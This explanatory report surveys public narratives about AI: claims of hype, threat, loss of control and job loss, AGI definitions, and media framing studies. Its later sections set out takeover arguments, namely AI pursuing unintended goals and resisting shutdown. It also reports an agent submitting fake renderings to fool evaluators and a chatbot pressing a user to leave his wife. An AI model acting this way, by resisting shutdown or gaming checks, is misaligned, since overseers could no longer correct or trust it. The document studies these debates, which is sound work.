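# Public narratives about AGI and AI threat in online discourse: the claims people repeat and how analysts catalogue them

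## What is a public narrative about AI, and where did today's come from?

A public narrative about artificial intelligence (AI) is a recurring story about what the technology is doing or will do to people. It links several claims, usually with a cause, someone responsible and an outcome, and people pass it on in news articles, posts, videos and conversation. Researchers have counted such stories in newspapers, on Reddit and on Twitter.

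Four claims recur in public narratives about AI. The hype claim is that companies and their admirers promise more than AI can deliver. The threat claim is that advanced AI endangers humanity, perhaps with extinction. The control claim is that people will be unable to steer or stop it. The jobs claim is that AI will take people's jobs.

People can believe more than one of these four claims. Someone can think that companies oversell AI and also that it will cost jobs, since an employer who believes the sales pitch may lay off staff whether or not the software can replace them. Someone else may find today's chatbots unimpressive and still fear a later system. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) offers rough evidence that people mix subjects in this way. It used a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to sort 152,485 Chinese posts about AI's social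 effects, and 31.37% of them crossed from one topic into another. The topics were things like misinformation and education, so the figure doesn't measure how often people combine the four claims, but it suggests that a scheme allowing only one topic per post would lose a lot of information.

### What people mean by AGI

Talk of hype, danger and control often concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. It began to spread after 2002, when Shane Legg proposed it to two colleagues as a book title. It still has no agreed definition. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) compared the influential definitions and classified the ways they differ.

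Definitions of AGI differ on whether to measure it by economic value. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but others object that people value more than paid work. Definitions also differ on whether AGI must perform physical tasks. The coffee test, which Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee, whereas Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework leaves physical tasks out. Some writers insist on humanlike inner processes, even consciousness, while others look only at results. Most require a broad range of abilities, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom does not. He would compare machines with the combined intellect of humanity as well as with a single person.

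Two people can therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agree about what every existing machine can do. A system that could write software as well as a good professional but couldn't find the kettle in a strange kitchen would have made some progress toward AGI by the charter's definition, but none by Wozniak's test.

How people define intelligence also affects how they understand the threat claim. Many definitions treat intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. People who accept this can imagine Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a hugely capable machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. The idea will probably seem confused to those who think intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having, so the two groups will misunderstand each other about danger as well as definitions.

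Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the disagreement to the word "intelligence", which people use to praise as well as to describe. Anyone defining it has to decide which abilities matter, and no experiment can settle that choice. They acknowledge that many of the definitions differ in emphasis and do not flatly contradict one another. Still, the differences are large enough to cause disputes. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), critics largely accepted the account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. More recently Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that some commercial models had already reached a kind of AGI, noting that the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers. *Pathways to AGI*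 (2026) reports her remark and adds that many definitions come from the companies that build the systems, which makes a common standard less likely.

People who disagree publicly about AI can still agree on a definition of AGI. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the claims made for language models, and Yoshua Bengio, who warns of the dangers of advanced AI, both co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper's standard, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on this standard and GPT-5 scored 57%, and notes that the systems' abilities were very uneven, with long-term memory a serious weakness. The same work attributes much of the apparent disagreement about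 when AGI will arrive to differing definitions, though some empirical disputes remain.

### One post, five levels

Here is an invented post of a familiar kind:

> Our company sacked half the support team and bought a chatbot that can't read an order number. AGI, my foot. Management fell for a sales pitch and we're the ones paying for it.

What an analyst records depends on the level at which the analyst reads it.

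| Level | What the analyst would record for the invented post |
|---|---|
| Topic | AI in customer service; job losses |
| Claim | "The chatbot cannot do the work"; "the company cut jobs and bought a chatbot"; by implication, "talk of AGI is exaggerated" |
| Stance | Against the chatbot and against management's decision; none towards, say, regulating AI |
| Frame | Problem: lost jobs and bad service. Cause: credulous managers. Judgment: unfair to staff. Remedy: none offered |
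| Narrative | Management as villain, support staff as victims, a conflict without a resolution |

The topic is what a text is about, and readers can infer very little about the narrative from it. Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann (2026), in *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging*, illustrate this with the sentence "A new government bill proposes a tax cut." One writer can use it in a story about growth for everyone, and another in a story about handouts to the rich. Similarly, a press release from the chatbot's vendor would share only a topic with our invented post.

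A claim is a single statement that someone can affirm or deny. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) treats it as the smallest unit of argument, while a full argument adds premises to a conclusion. In the post, the unread order number is a premise, and the conclusion is that management bought a fantasy. The post contains both the hype claim and the jobs claim. Nobody can settle whether "AGI, my foot" is true until the writer says what they mean by AGI.

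A stance is always toward a target, and it differs from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) offers the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. Analysts also can't infer stance from topic. Counting every Chinese post about long-term and existential risk as alarmed would have overstated the alarm substantially, because 62.2% of those posts took a negative stance and more than a third were neutral or positive.

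In Entman's classic account (*Framing*, 1993), framing means selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the option with a certain outcome was described as one where 200 people "will be saved", 72% chose it, but 22% chose the same option when the description was that 400 "will die". Entman warns, however, that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader, because readers bring their own ideas to the text.

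Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, say a narrative needs a hero, villain or victim, a conflict that someone fuels or resolves, and a link to a wider cultural story, such as the idea that people do best without outside control. One news article they analyze discusses the effects of warming on animals, so a coarser reading could mistake it for the usual "polar bear" story of human guilt. Its actual message is that the animals are fine and that the scientists who say otherwise mislead the public. Annotators who identified a narrative's components agreed on the resulting narrative 63% of the time, compared with 37% for those who picked one directly from 16 descriptions.

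Strictly, the invented post is only an instance of a narrative. Under the definition that Fraile-Hernández and colleagues adopt, a narrative must apply to many situations, so a story about one firm's layoffs becomes a narrative when people tell it about firm after firm. The difference between narratives and frames remains disputed. *Mapping News Narratives Using LLMs and Narrative-Structured Text Embeddings* (2024) treats narratives as more complex, since one can compress a narrative into a frame but not expand a frame into a narrative, and describes the distinction as blurry in practice. Some published counts of "narratives" are therefore counts of topics or frames.

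### From electronic brains to ChatGPT

In the 1950s and 1960s, the press largely presented computers as mysterious, frightening brains that were smarter than people, according to research cited in *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024). The paper calls stories that give machines humanlike or superhuman faculties "strong" narratives, and stories about the systems people already use "weak" ones. The threat claim usually appears in strong narratives, while the jobs claim can appear in either. The invented post is a weak narrative that mocks a word borrowed from strong ones.

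The best long record is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), which covers more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, then paid three online workers per paragraph to rate its optimism and mark any hopes or concerns it expressed from a fixed list. That list already included forerunners of all four claims: lack of progress, a "singularity" (a runaway leap in machine intelligence) that harms humanity, loss of control, and the displacement of workers.

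Coverage of AI fell during the "AI winter", a slump in the field that began in 1987. Coverage reached its low in 1995 and climbed steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the whole period, but the worries changed. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988 and then declined, apart from a late uptick. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control more than tripled compared with the 1980s, and the share that mentioned worry about jobs rose sharply towards the end. Because these are shares of AI coverage, growth in coverage alone cannot explain the increases.

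The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, however, and one worker's tick was enough to count a mention. Fast and Horvitz chose that lenient rule after a test on another concern, military uses. In that test, about a fifth of the paragraphs with one tick were false alarms, but requiring two ticks would have missed 41% of the genuine cases. The direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its exact size. A classifier they trained on the Times paragraphs found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, which gives the trend some support from outside the newspaper. Horvitz himself had co-chaired the 2008–09 panel on AI's long-term future, and a front-page story reported on its meeting shortly before the rise in coverage.

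OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after that date. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, just over sixfold (their abstract says tenfold, which these figures do not support). They gathered the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so some of the increase could come from the search engine, but the increase is still large even with a generous allowance for that.

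Language of danger or risk also became more common, appearing in 37.7% of articles before ChatGPT's launch and 44.8% after. The share of "warning" language tripled. Two annotators read 400 sentences that contained danger language, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase concerned fraud, cheating in exams and other particular abuses rather than extinction, while broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused the change.

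Ordinary users had their own Reddit forum, r/ChatGPT, one day after the chatbot launched. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tracks the forum from its start and finds that posts came to treat the chatbot more as an everyday product and less as a marvel. Newspapers and users may therefore tell different stories about AI at the same time.

### Why anyone catalogues the claims

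Fast and Horvitz gave two practical reasons for tracking what people hope and fear about AI. Worries can turn into regulation, and expectations that run too far ahead of the technology end in disappointment. Unlike survey answers, online posts are unprompted, so they can contain themes that survey writers didn't think to ask about. However, the people who post are not a representative sample of the public.

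Campaigners and companies have a more self-interested reason to catalogue what people already say, because it helps them predict which messages are likely to catch on and which attacks to expect. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, review the sociology of "framing contests", in which activists and their opponents each promote their own reading of events and try to discredit the other's. Recyclers in the United States once had to fight the phrase "resource recovery", which grouped recycling with burning rubbish, and they gained ground by changing it to "resource recovery and recycling". Firms cultivate frames too. Volkswagen prospered as the maker of the "people's car" and faltered when it lost that image. These examples come from other industries, so applying them to AI is an inference, though a modest one.

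Harm monitoring is the newest reason. Databases of AI incidents depend largely on news reports and expert submissions, which arrive late and miss private troubles. So for *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, a team based mostly at Google, searched 5.7 million Reddit posts and kept about 575,000 that described harm from AI. They treat the posts as early-warning signals, not proof, and note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Looking back, Dai and colleagues found that their own method could have detected users' growing emotional attachment to ChatGPT by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it.

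A catalogue's purpose also determines what it includes. Rowe and colleagues were looking for harms, so they included posts about hypothetical dangers only if the writer clearly expressed anxiety, dread or distress. They would exclude a calm prediction that AI will end humanity, though a researcher studying the threat claim would consider that post highly relevant.

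## What do people mean when they say AI is hype?

People who call AI hype may be making any of at least five claims: that today's systems can't do what their makers say, that AGI is an empty idea, that talk of danger is advertising, that investors have inflated a bubble, or that managers are forcing bad tools on their staff. Several well-known critics hold most of these views, but different evidence bears on each. If an AI system proved a famous theorem, that would count against the claim that such systems only shuffle words, but it would not show whether shares in the company that built it were overpriced.

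The posts in this table are invented.

| Claim | How a post might put it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The systems don't work as advertised | "It's autocomplete with a marketing budget" | Success at tasks that critics said were out of reach |
| AGI is an empty idea | "AGI is whatever the next funding round needs" | A definition that opponents could apply and get the same answer |
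| Danger talk is marketing | "They say it could kill us so we'll think it's powerful" | Warnings from people who gain nothing by giving them |
| The investment is a bubble | "It's 1999 again" | Profits that justify the prices investors paid |
| Managers impose tools that don't work | "Now I fix the bot's mistakes on top of my own job" | Better or cheaper results in the workplace concerned |

### The systems don't do what people say they do

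The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are probably the best-known advocates of the hype claim. In *The AI Con* (2025), they define hype as talking something up so that people feel they must buy it or invest in it early or miss out. They call "AI" a marketing term because it covers at least five kinds of automation: making decisions (such as who gets bail), classifying images, recommending films, transcribing or translating, and generating text and pictures. They argue that the shared name makes unrelated products look like the work of one intelligence. Chatbots add to this illusion because people find it hard to read fluent prose without imagining a mind behind it. The jacket of the British edition has "LOL" as the answer to whether AI will replace even doctors and teachers.

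In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined how ChatGPT acquired its reputation. The study covers the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis identifies four building blocks of the hype. In the earliest, which Bareis calls "strategic ignorance", companies presented a program that predicts likely sequences of words as though it were a store of knowledge. OpenAI invited users to "Ask me anything!" on its landing page, although the first ChatGPT could not look anything up and sometimes invented facts.

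That is a fair criticism of how OpenAI sold the 2022 product, but it has held up poorly as a limit on what such systems could ever do. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, endorsed a version of that limit in 2025, writing that large models can only "reflect, compress, even remix" what people have already created. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The proof is correct whichever account is true.

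Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had solved two open problems in black-hole physics. It also reported that they had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer could check every step. Mathematicians had proved the theorem decades earlier, so formalising it was a work of translation. The black-hole results were new, though, and if all this work counts as remixing, so does much of what scientists do.

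Mathematics suits AI unusually well, however, because a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for most paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours, at a median price of $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

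The score has risen fast since then. A Chinese technology report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), put Claude Fable 5 at 16.1% in July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Better models may not account for all of the rise. By July the testers had added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and they let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its rivals. But the source of the improvement doesn't matter to a client. The claim that AI agents can hardly ever complete a real freelance job was right in late 2025 but is now wrong.

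The evidence still supports more modest versions of the claim. Fable 5.2 failed on nearly 59% of the projects. The index leaves out physical work, work that involves dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It covers only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork, so the model's 41.3% success rate is not the share of remote work that AI can do. The research organisation Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% on the scoring guide. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

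Bender and Hanna recommend saying "automation" instead of "AI" and naming the exact task being automated. This is good advice for both sides, because a new proof by a language model and a wrongful arrest based on a face-matching error are evidence about different systems, and neither shows how well the other system works.

### AGI is an empty idea

In a separate essay, *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that AGI has no precise meaning and that its definitions suit whoever offers them. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. That standard is clear enough, but it measures commercial success rather than intelligence. They also object to how people use the term, as when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested that nobody need worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI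 will solve climate change. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", since a large enough future benefit can excuse any present harm.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that the idea of AGI lasts because it comes with a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date, which nobody can check now. The paper calls this "deep hype". Ordinary hype fades quickly because the product arrives and people can see whether it works. Four of the uncertainties that sustain deep hype concern AGI itself: what it is, what it will be used for, when it will come and how it will make money. Another five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

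"Sociotechnical fictions" fill these gaps. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the phrase for imagined technologies that people in science and industry describe as almost here. Audiences don't recognise them as fiction because experts are telling the story. Venture capitalists then invest in these technologies, which makes the story more believable and attracts more money. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, a record for a private technology start-up, with AGI research as a stated purpose.

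This explains well how a vague goal can keep attracting funds. It does not show that AGI is impossible, though Belsunces Gonçalves sometimes writes as if that were settled. The evidence of "shifting timelines" is also weaker than it looks, because the forecasts come largely from different people, and a disagreement between two people does not show that either changed their forecast. Shane Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028 in 2011, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. A better example is the 2024 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AGI could arrive as early as 2026 or much later, which no arrival date could prove wrong.

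Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further and says the concept is confused. His paper, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an illusion that distracts people from governing digital technology. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) summarises an earlier version as an attack on three fallacies:

- that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's
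- that machines would have humanlike goals, desires and an urge to preserve themselves
- that superior powers of calculation would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and institutions

Only the first of these is about whether AGI makes sense. The other two are objections to the threat claim, and someone could accept both and still expect machines to outdo people at every intellectual task. Better test scores therefore do little to refute them, because a system may be excellent at mathematics and still have no desires, or no way to take control of a power station.

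Critics of AGI often cite a survey of nearly 500 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. According to the AI Now Institute, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* adds that 77% would rather prioritize systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. The survey supports doubts about the method and the priority, but researchers who think scaling won't produce AGI presumably still consider the term meaningful. The survey also predates all the 2026 results above.

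People who take AGI seriously can reply that a vague word may still describe a real change, just as children become adults even though countries disagree about the age at which adulthood begins. Researchers can also choose a definition and measure against it, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, or drop the word altogether. The Remote Labor Index doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence, and its top score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. The charge that the term is empty is therefore strong against a promise such as "AGI will fix the climate", which names neither a machine nor a method, but much weaker against a worry about a specific ability that researchers can test.

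### Talk of danger is marketing

Bender and Hanna open their book with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna regard such numbers as fantasy that looks mathematical. They call the language of p(doom) a ruse that makes AI's builders seem godlike and distracts the public from the people automated systems already harm.

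The other three building blocks in Bareis support part of this. One is the "weird and eerie", as when a Times journalist published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Another is the "battle", in which the press covers competition between companies as an arms race. The last is the apocalypse, which peaked in 2023 with two open letters. Signatories of one asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and signatories of the other compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders of AI companies joined in the warnings, but none of the companies paused. Because Bareis picked the 17 figures for their prominence, the study can show how famous people talked but not how much of all danger talk comes from people with something to sell.

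Critics conflate the claim that people call AI dangerous to sell it with the claim that such warnings help the industry whatever the speaker intends. The AI Now Institute argues mainly for the second claim. It says the warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the belief that the United States must keep the technology from China.

The claim that people warn about AI to promote it doesn't hold in general, because many of them have no AI product to sell. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are academics. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found the current approach to AI, left Google in 2023 and began warning in public. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI development shut down altogether, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to promote it.

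The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the extinction statement, is a better example of this than any individual. It helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on large AI developers. Bareis reports that big technology companies lobbied against the bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The centre also led work on the Remote Labor Index with the company Scale AI. Their main finding in 2025 was that the best AI agent failed on 97.5% of the projects. An organisation trying to make AI look all-powerful would be unlikely to have published that result.

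Critics can answer some of this by noting that people with no product to sell may still have funders, and that technology fortunes pay for much of the work on extinction risk. Bareis notes that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which finances many of these projects. A company may also welcome vague talk about the end of the world while fighting any bill that would make it liable. But fear isn't the industry's only sales pitch. The investor Marc Andreessen, also among Bareis's 17, has described preventable deaths that result from slowing AI down as "a form of murder".

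Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported in June that Anthropic was releasing a kind of model it had initially deemed too dangerous to release. A sceptic will see the earlier warning as marketing for the launch. Anthropic says that the public version, Fable, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model. Both readings fit the order of events. Deciding between them requires knowing whether the model could do what the company feared and whether the safeguards work. The commercial motive settles neither question, because a company can profit from warning about a real danger.

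### The investment is a bubble

People who call AI a bubble mean that investors have paid more for AI companies, chips and data centres than future profits will justify. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI keeps the money coming, because a breakthrough that is always said to be near can justify each new round of spending. It compares the present with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the US government spent a billion dollars on broad advances in AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and missed its own targets. The sums are much larger now, with a stated budget of $500 billion for the Stargate data-centre project alone.

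Better AI reduces the risk of a crash caused by the technology not working, but it doesn't guarantee that investors will get their money back. Many people who bought internet shares in 1999 were right about the internet and still lost their savings. Competition can also force companies to pass most of the benefit on to customers. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a lower price than its predecessor, which is good for buyers but good for shareholders only if buyers respond by using much more of it.

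Recent evidence on returns from AI is lukewarm. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before. Hong and colleagues also observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They suggest this is partly because test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and because developers sometimes train a model for the test.

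These findings are consistent with a bubble, but also with a useful technology that companies are slow to adopt. McKinsey's figure counts companies, so a few firms with enormous gains would barely change it. The bubble claim depends on how much AI companies earn compared with what investors paid for them, which neither source examines. Capability tests won't settle that question, and for now the claim is plausible but unproven.

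### Managers impose tools that don't work

This complaint is about particular workplaces. Bender and Hanna argue that AI hype threatens to replace stable careers with gig work and good services with cheap imitations. They can also call AI a con without contradicting themselves, since a manager may act on a false sales pitch.

Their clearest cases are two arrests in Detroit based on facial recognition errors that a person could have caught by looking. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a search of 49 million photographs had matched his driving licence to footage of a thief. The detectives admitted the mistake only when Williams held the picture beside his own face. In 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a theft by someone who was not visibly pregnant.

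Progress at the frontier doesn't resolve this complaint, because workers have to use the tool their company bought. The support team in the earlier invented post had a chatbot that couldn't read an order number, and Fable 5.2's ability to solve problems about black holes wouldn't help them. Even a company that buys the best agent needs someone to notice when it fails, and it still fails most of the tasks on the Remote Labor Index.

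Managers also can't safely leave the checking to more AI. According to 新智元, the index's testers tried automated judges in July and found that the judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. For one 3D-modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a judge could have detected only by opening the 3D model. The savings may also be smaller than expected. Fable 5's spending limit was $150 a project, not far below the $200 median cost of the freelance projects, although many of its jobs may have cost less than the limit.

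An angry post is still one side's account of one workplace, and people whose new software works well have little reason to write about it. A tool that deserved its bad reputation in 2024 may also have changed since, so anyone checking the claim needs to know which tool the writer used and when.

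## What do people mean when they say AI threatens humanity or cannot be controlled?

Claims that AI threatens humanity or cannot be controlled are about systems that do far more than anyone wants, while people who call AI hype mostly complain about systems that do less than their makers promised. Many posts combine the threat and control claims ("it'll escape and kill us all"), but either could be true without the other. The posts in this table are invented.

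| | People can control the AI | People cannot control the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is in danger | "A dictator with a loyal robot army never has to retire" | "It'll want the power stations, and we'll be in the way" |
| Humanity is not in danger | "It sorts my email and that's about it" | "Everyone has a copy now, so good luck recalling it" |

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. Its five categories depend on who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. Solving the control problem would not remove the danger, because an AI that released a plague on a government's orders would be under perfect control.

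*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from two other catastrophes: the collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. A ruler could use AI that always obeys to disempower everyone else, so a post saying that AI "threatens humanity" may be about tyranny.

A program that copies itself from computer to computer may be impossible to remove and still do little harm, so the claim that an uncontrolled AI would be lethal needs a further argument. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) offers one, called the Human Fragility Argument. People need particular physical, chemical and biological conditions to survive, and most possible states of the Earth would not provide them. An unstoppable AI that transformed the planet would therefore probably make it unlivable as a side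 effect if nobody had tried to make the AI safe. The argument concerns AI powerful enough to transform the planet, so it gives little reason to fear a weaker system that has escaped control.

### From "smarter than us" to "we cannot stop it"

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses the threat claim as an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one of them.

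In the longer version that circulates in public, AI becomes far more capable than people and pursues goals that nobody chose, because its developers failed to give it the ones they intended. Whatever its goals are, it can achieve them better if it stays switched on and gathers resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. It outwits anyone who tries to stop it and uses the world in ways that leave no room for people.

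Critics reject different steps. A forum post, *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, gives them made-up names according to where they leave the argument.

| Step | Who leaves here | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people | "Fizzlers" | Progress will stall |
| Its goals set it against us | "Why-skeptics" | It would have no motive to harm us |
| We cannot stop it | "Solvabilists" | People can learn to make it safe |
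| It destroys humanity | "How-skeptics" | It would lack the means |
| That would be terrible | "Anthropociders" | Machines would be acceptable successors |

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people make these arguments. It catalogues what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The most common optimistic argument about existential risk, made by ten guests, was that progress was narrow and gradual, with no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. This argument is less convincing now, given the mathematics that AI systems have produced since the last of those interviews. Another guest made a stronger version, arguing that improving one part of a complex system creates bottlenecks elsewhere. On this view, science needs exponentially more resources to keep its output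 steady, and AI that improves itself would face the same problem. Impressive results don't refute this unless the resources needed to produce them are also falling.

Five of the guests, all why-skeptics, argued that people seek dominance because natural selection made them that way, whereas engineers design AI and need not give it such drives. Twelve guests made the most common pessimistic argument, that a system with an entirely different goal would still have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. This argument avoids the skeptics' objection because it doesn't assume a drive for power. One guest took a middle position, that whether an AI tries to preserve itself depends on how people design it. If that is right, settling the dispute requires evidence about the goals that particular training methods produce, not just reasoning about intelligence in general.

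The step "we cannot stop it" draws the most obvious objection, which is that computers have off switches. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics averaged 2.93. Safety researchers worry that a capable system would anticipate an attempt to turn it off and prevent it.

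The philosophy paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading presentations of the problem support the fear that people could fail to shut AI down, with catastrophic results. It concludes that a clearer account of the problem may weaken the traditional arguments for existential risk. It also finds that some proposed technical solutions impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the AI less useful. Companies racing to develop AI therefore have a reason not to adopt these solutions, even if they work.

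How-skeptics doubt that even an uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity. One podcast guest argued that AI will become very intelligent before it becomes robust, so it will still need people to keep the power on. The guest's reasoning was that if AI brought down civilisation, it would stop running too, and some humans would survive. This is a serious objection to predictions of a takeover in the near future, but it weakens if people build robots that can maintain power stations and chip factories.

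Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that *AI Survival Stories* considers the next few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues use that horizon to defend the paper against critics. They doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself, and add that over thousands of years even nation-states pose serious risks of extinction. Both points are reasonable, but a high probability over millennia is compatible with a tiny one over the next decade. People who quote a "p(doom)" online seldom give the period it covers.

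In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung thinks the categories in *AI Survival Stories* don't cover some futures with many superhuman AIs. Adding up the ways humanity might survive works only if the list is complete, because leaving some out would make doom look more likely than it is.

Eight podcast guests accepted that AI could be dangerous to civilisation but said that the danger lay in what people would do with it. They reject the control claim but keep much of the threat claim, which is one reason to count the two separately. Koçak and colleagues list them as separate topics. Their method assigned 324 conclusions to "alignment and control" and 209 to "existential and extinction risk", with some counted in both because a conclusion could have up to three topics. Giving each speaker a single label would also mislead. The AI researcher Sergey Levine, for example,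 said that current risks come from misuse and from systems that aren't safe or reliable enough, rather than from systems that are too capable. The method classed his conclusion as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about the safety of AI systems.

Some critics say that the whole subject draws attention away from present harms, without disputing any step in the argument for AI risk. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said this in a 2024 interview. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument. It is about priorities, so it could be correct even if the danger is real, and refuting it would not show that AI will kill anyone.

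People who hold one objection to claims about AI risk tend to hold others. Field found that experts fell into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first group tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch would be enough. People in the second expected AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control on their own. The groups overlapped on one point, with 77% of all respondents agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also thought people generally overstate them.

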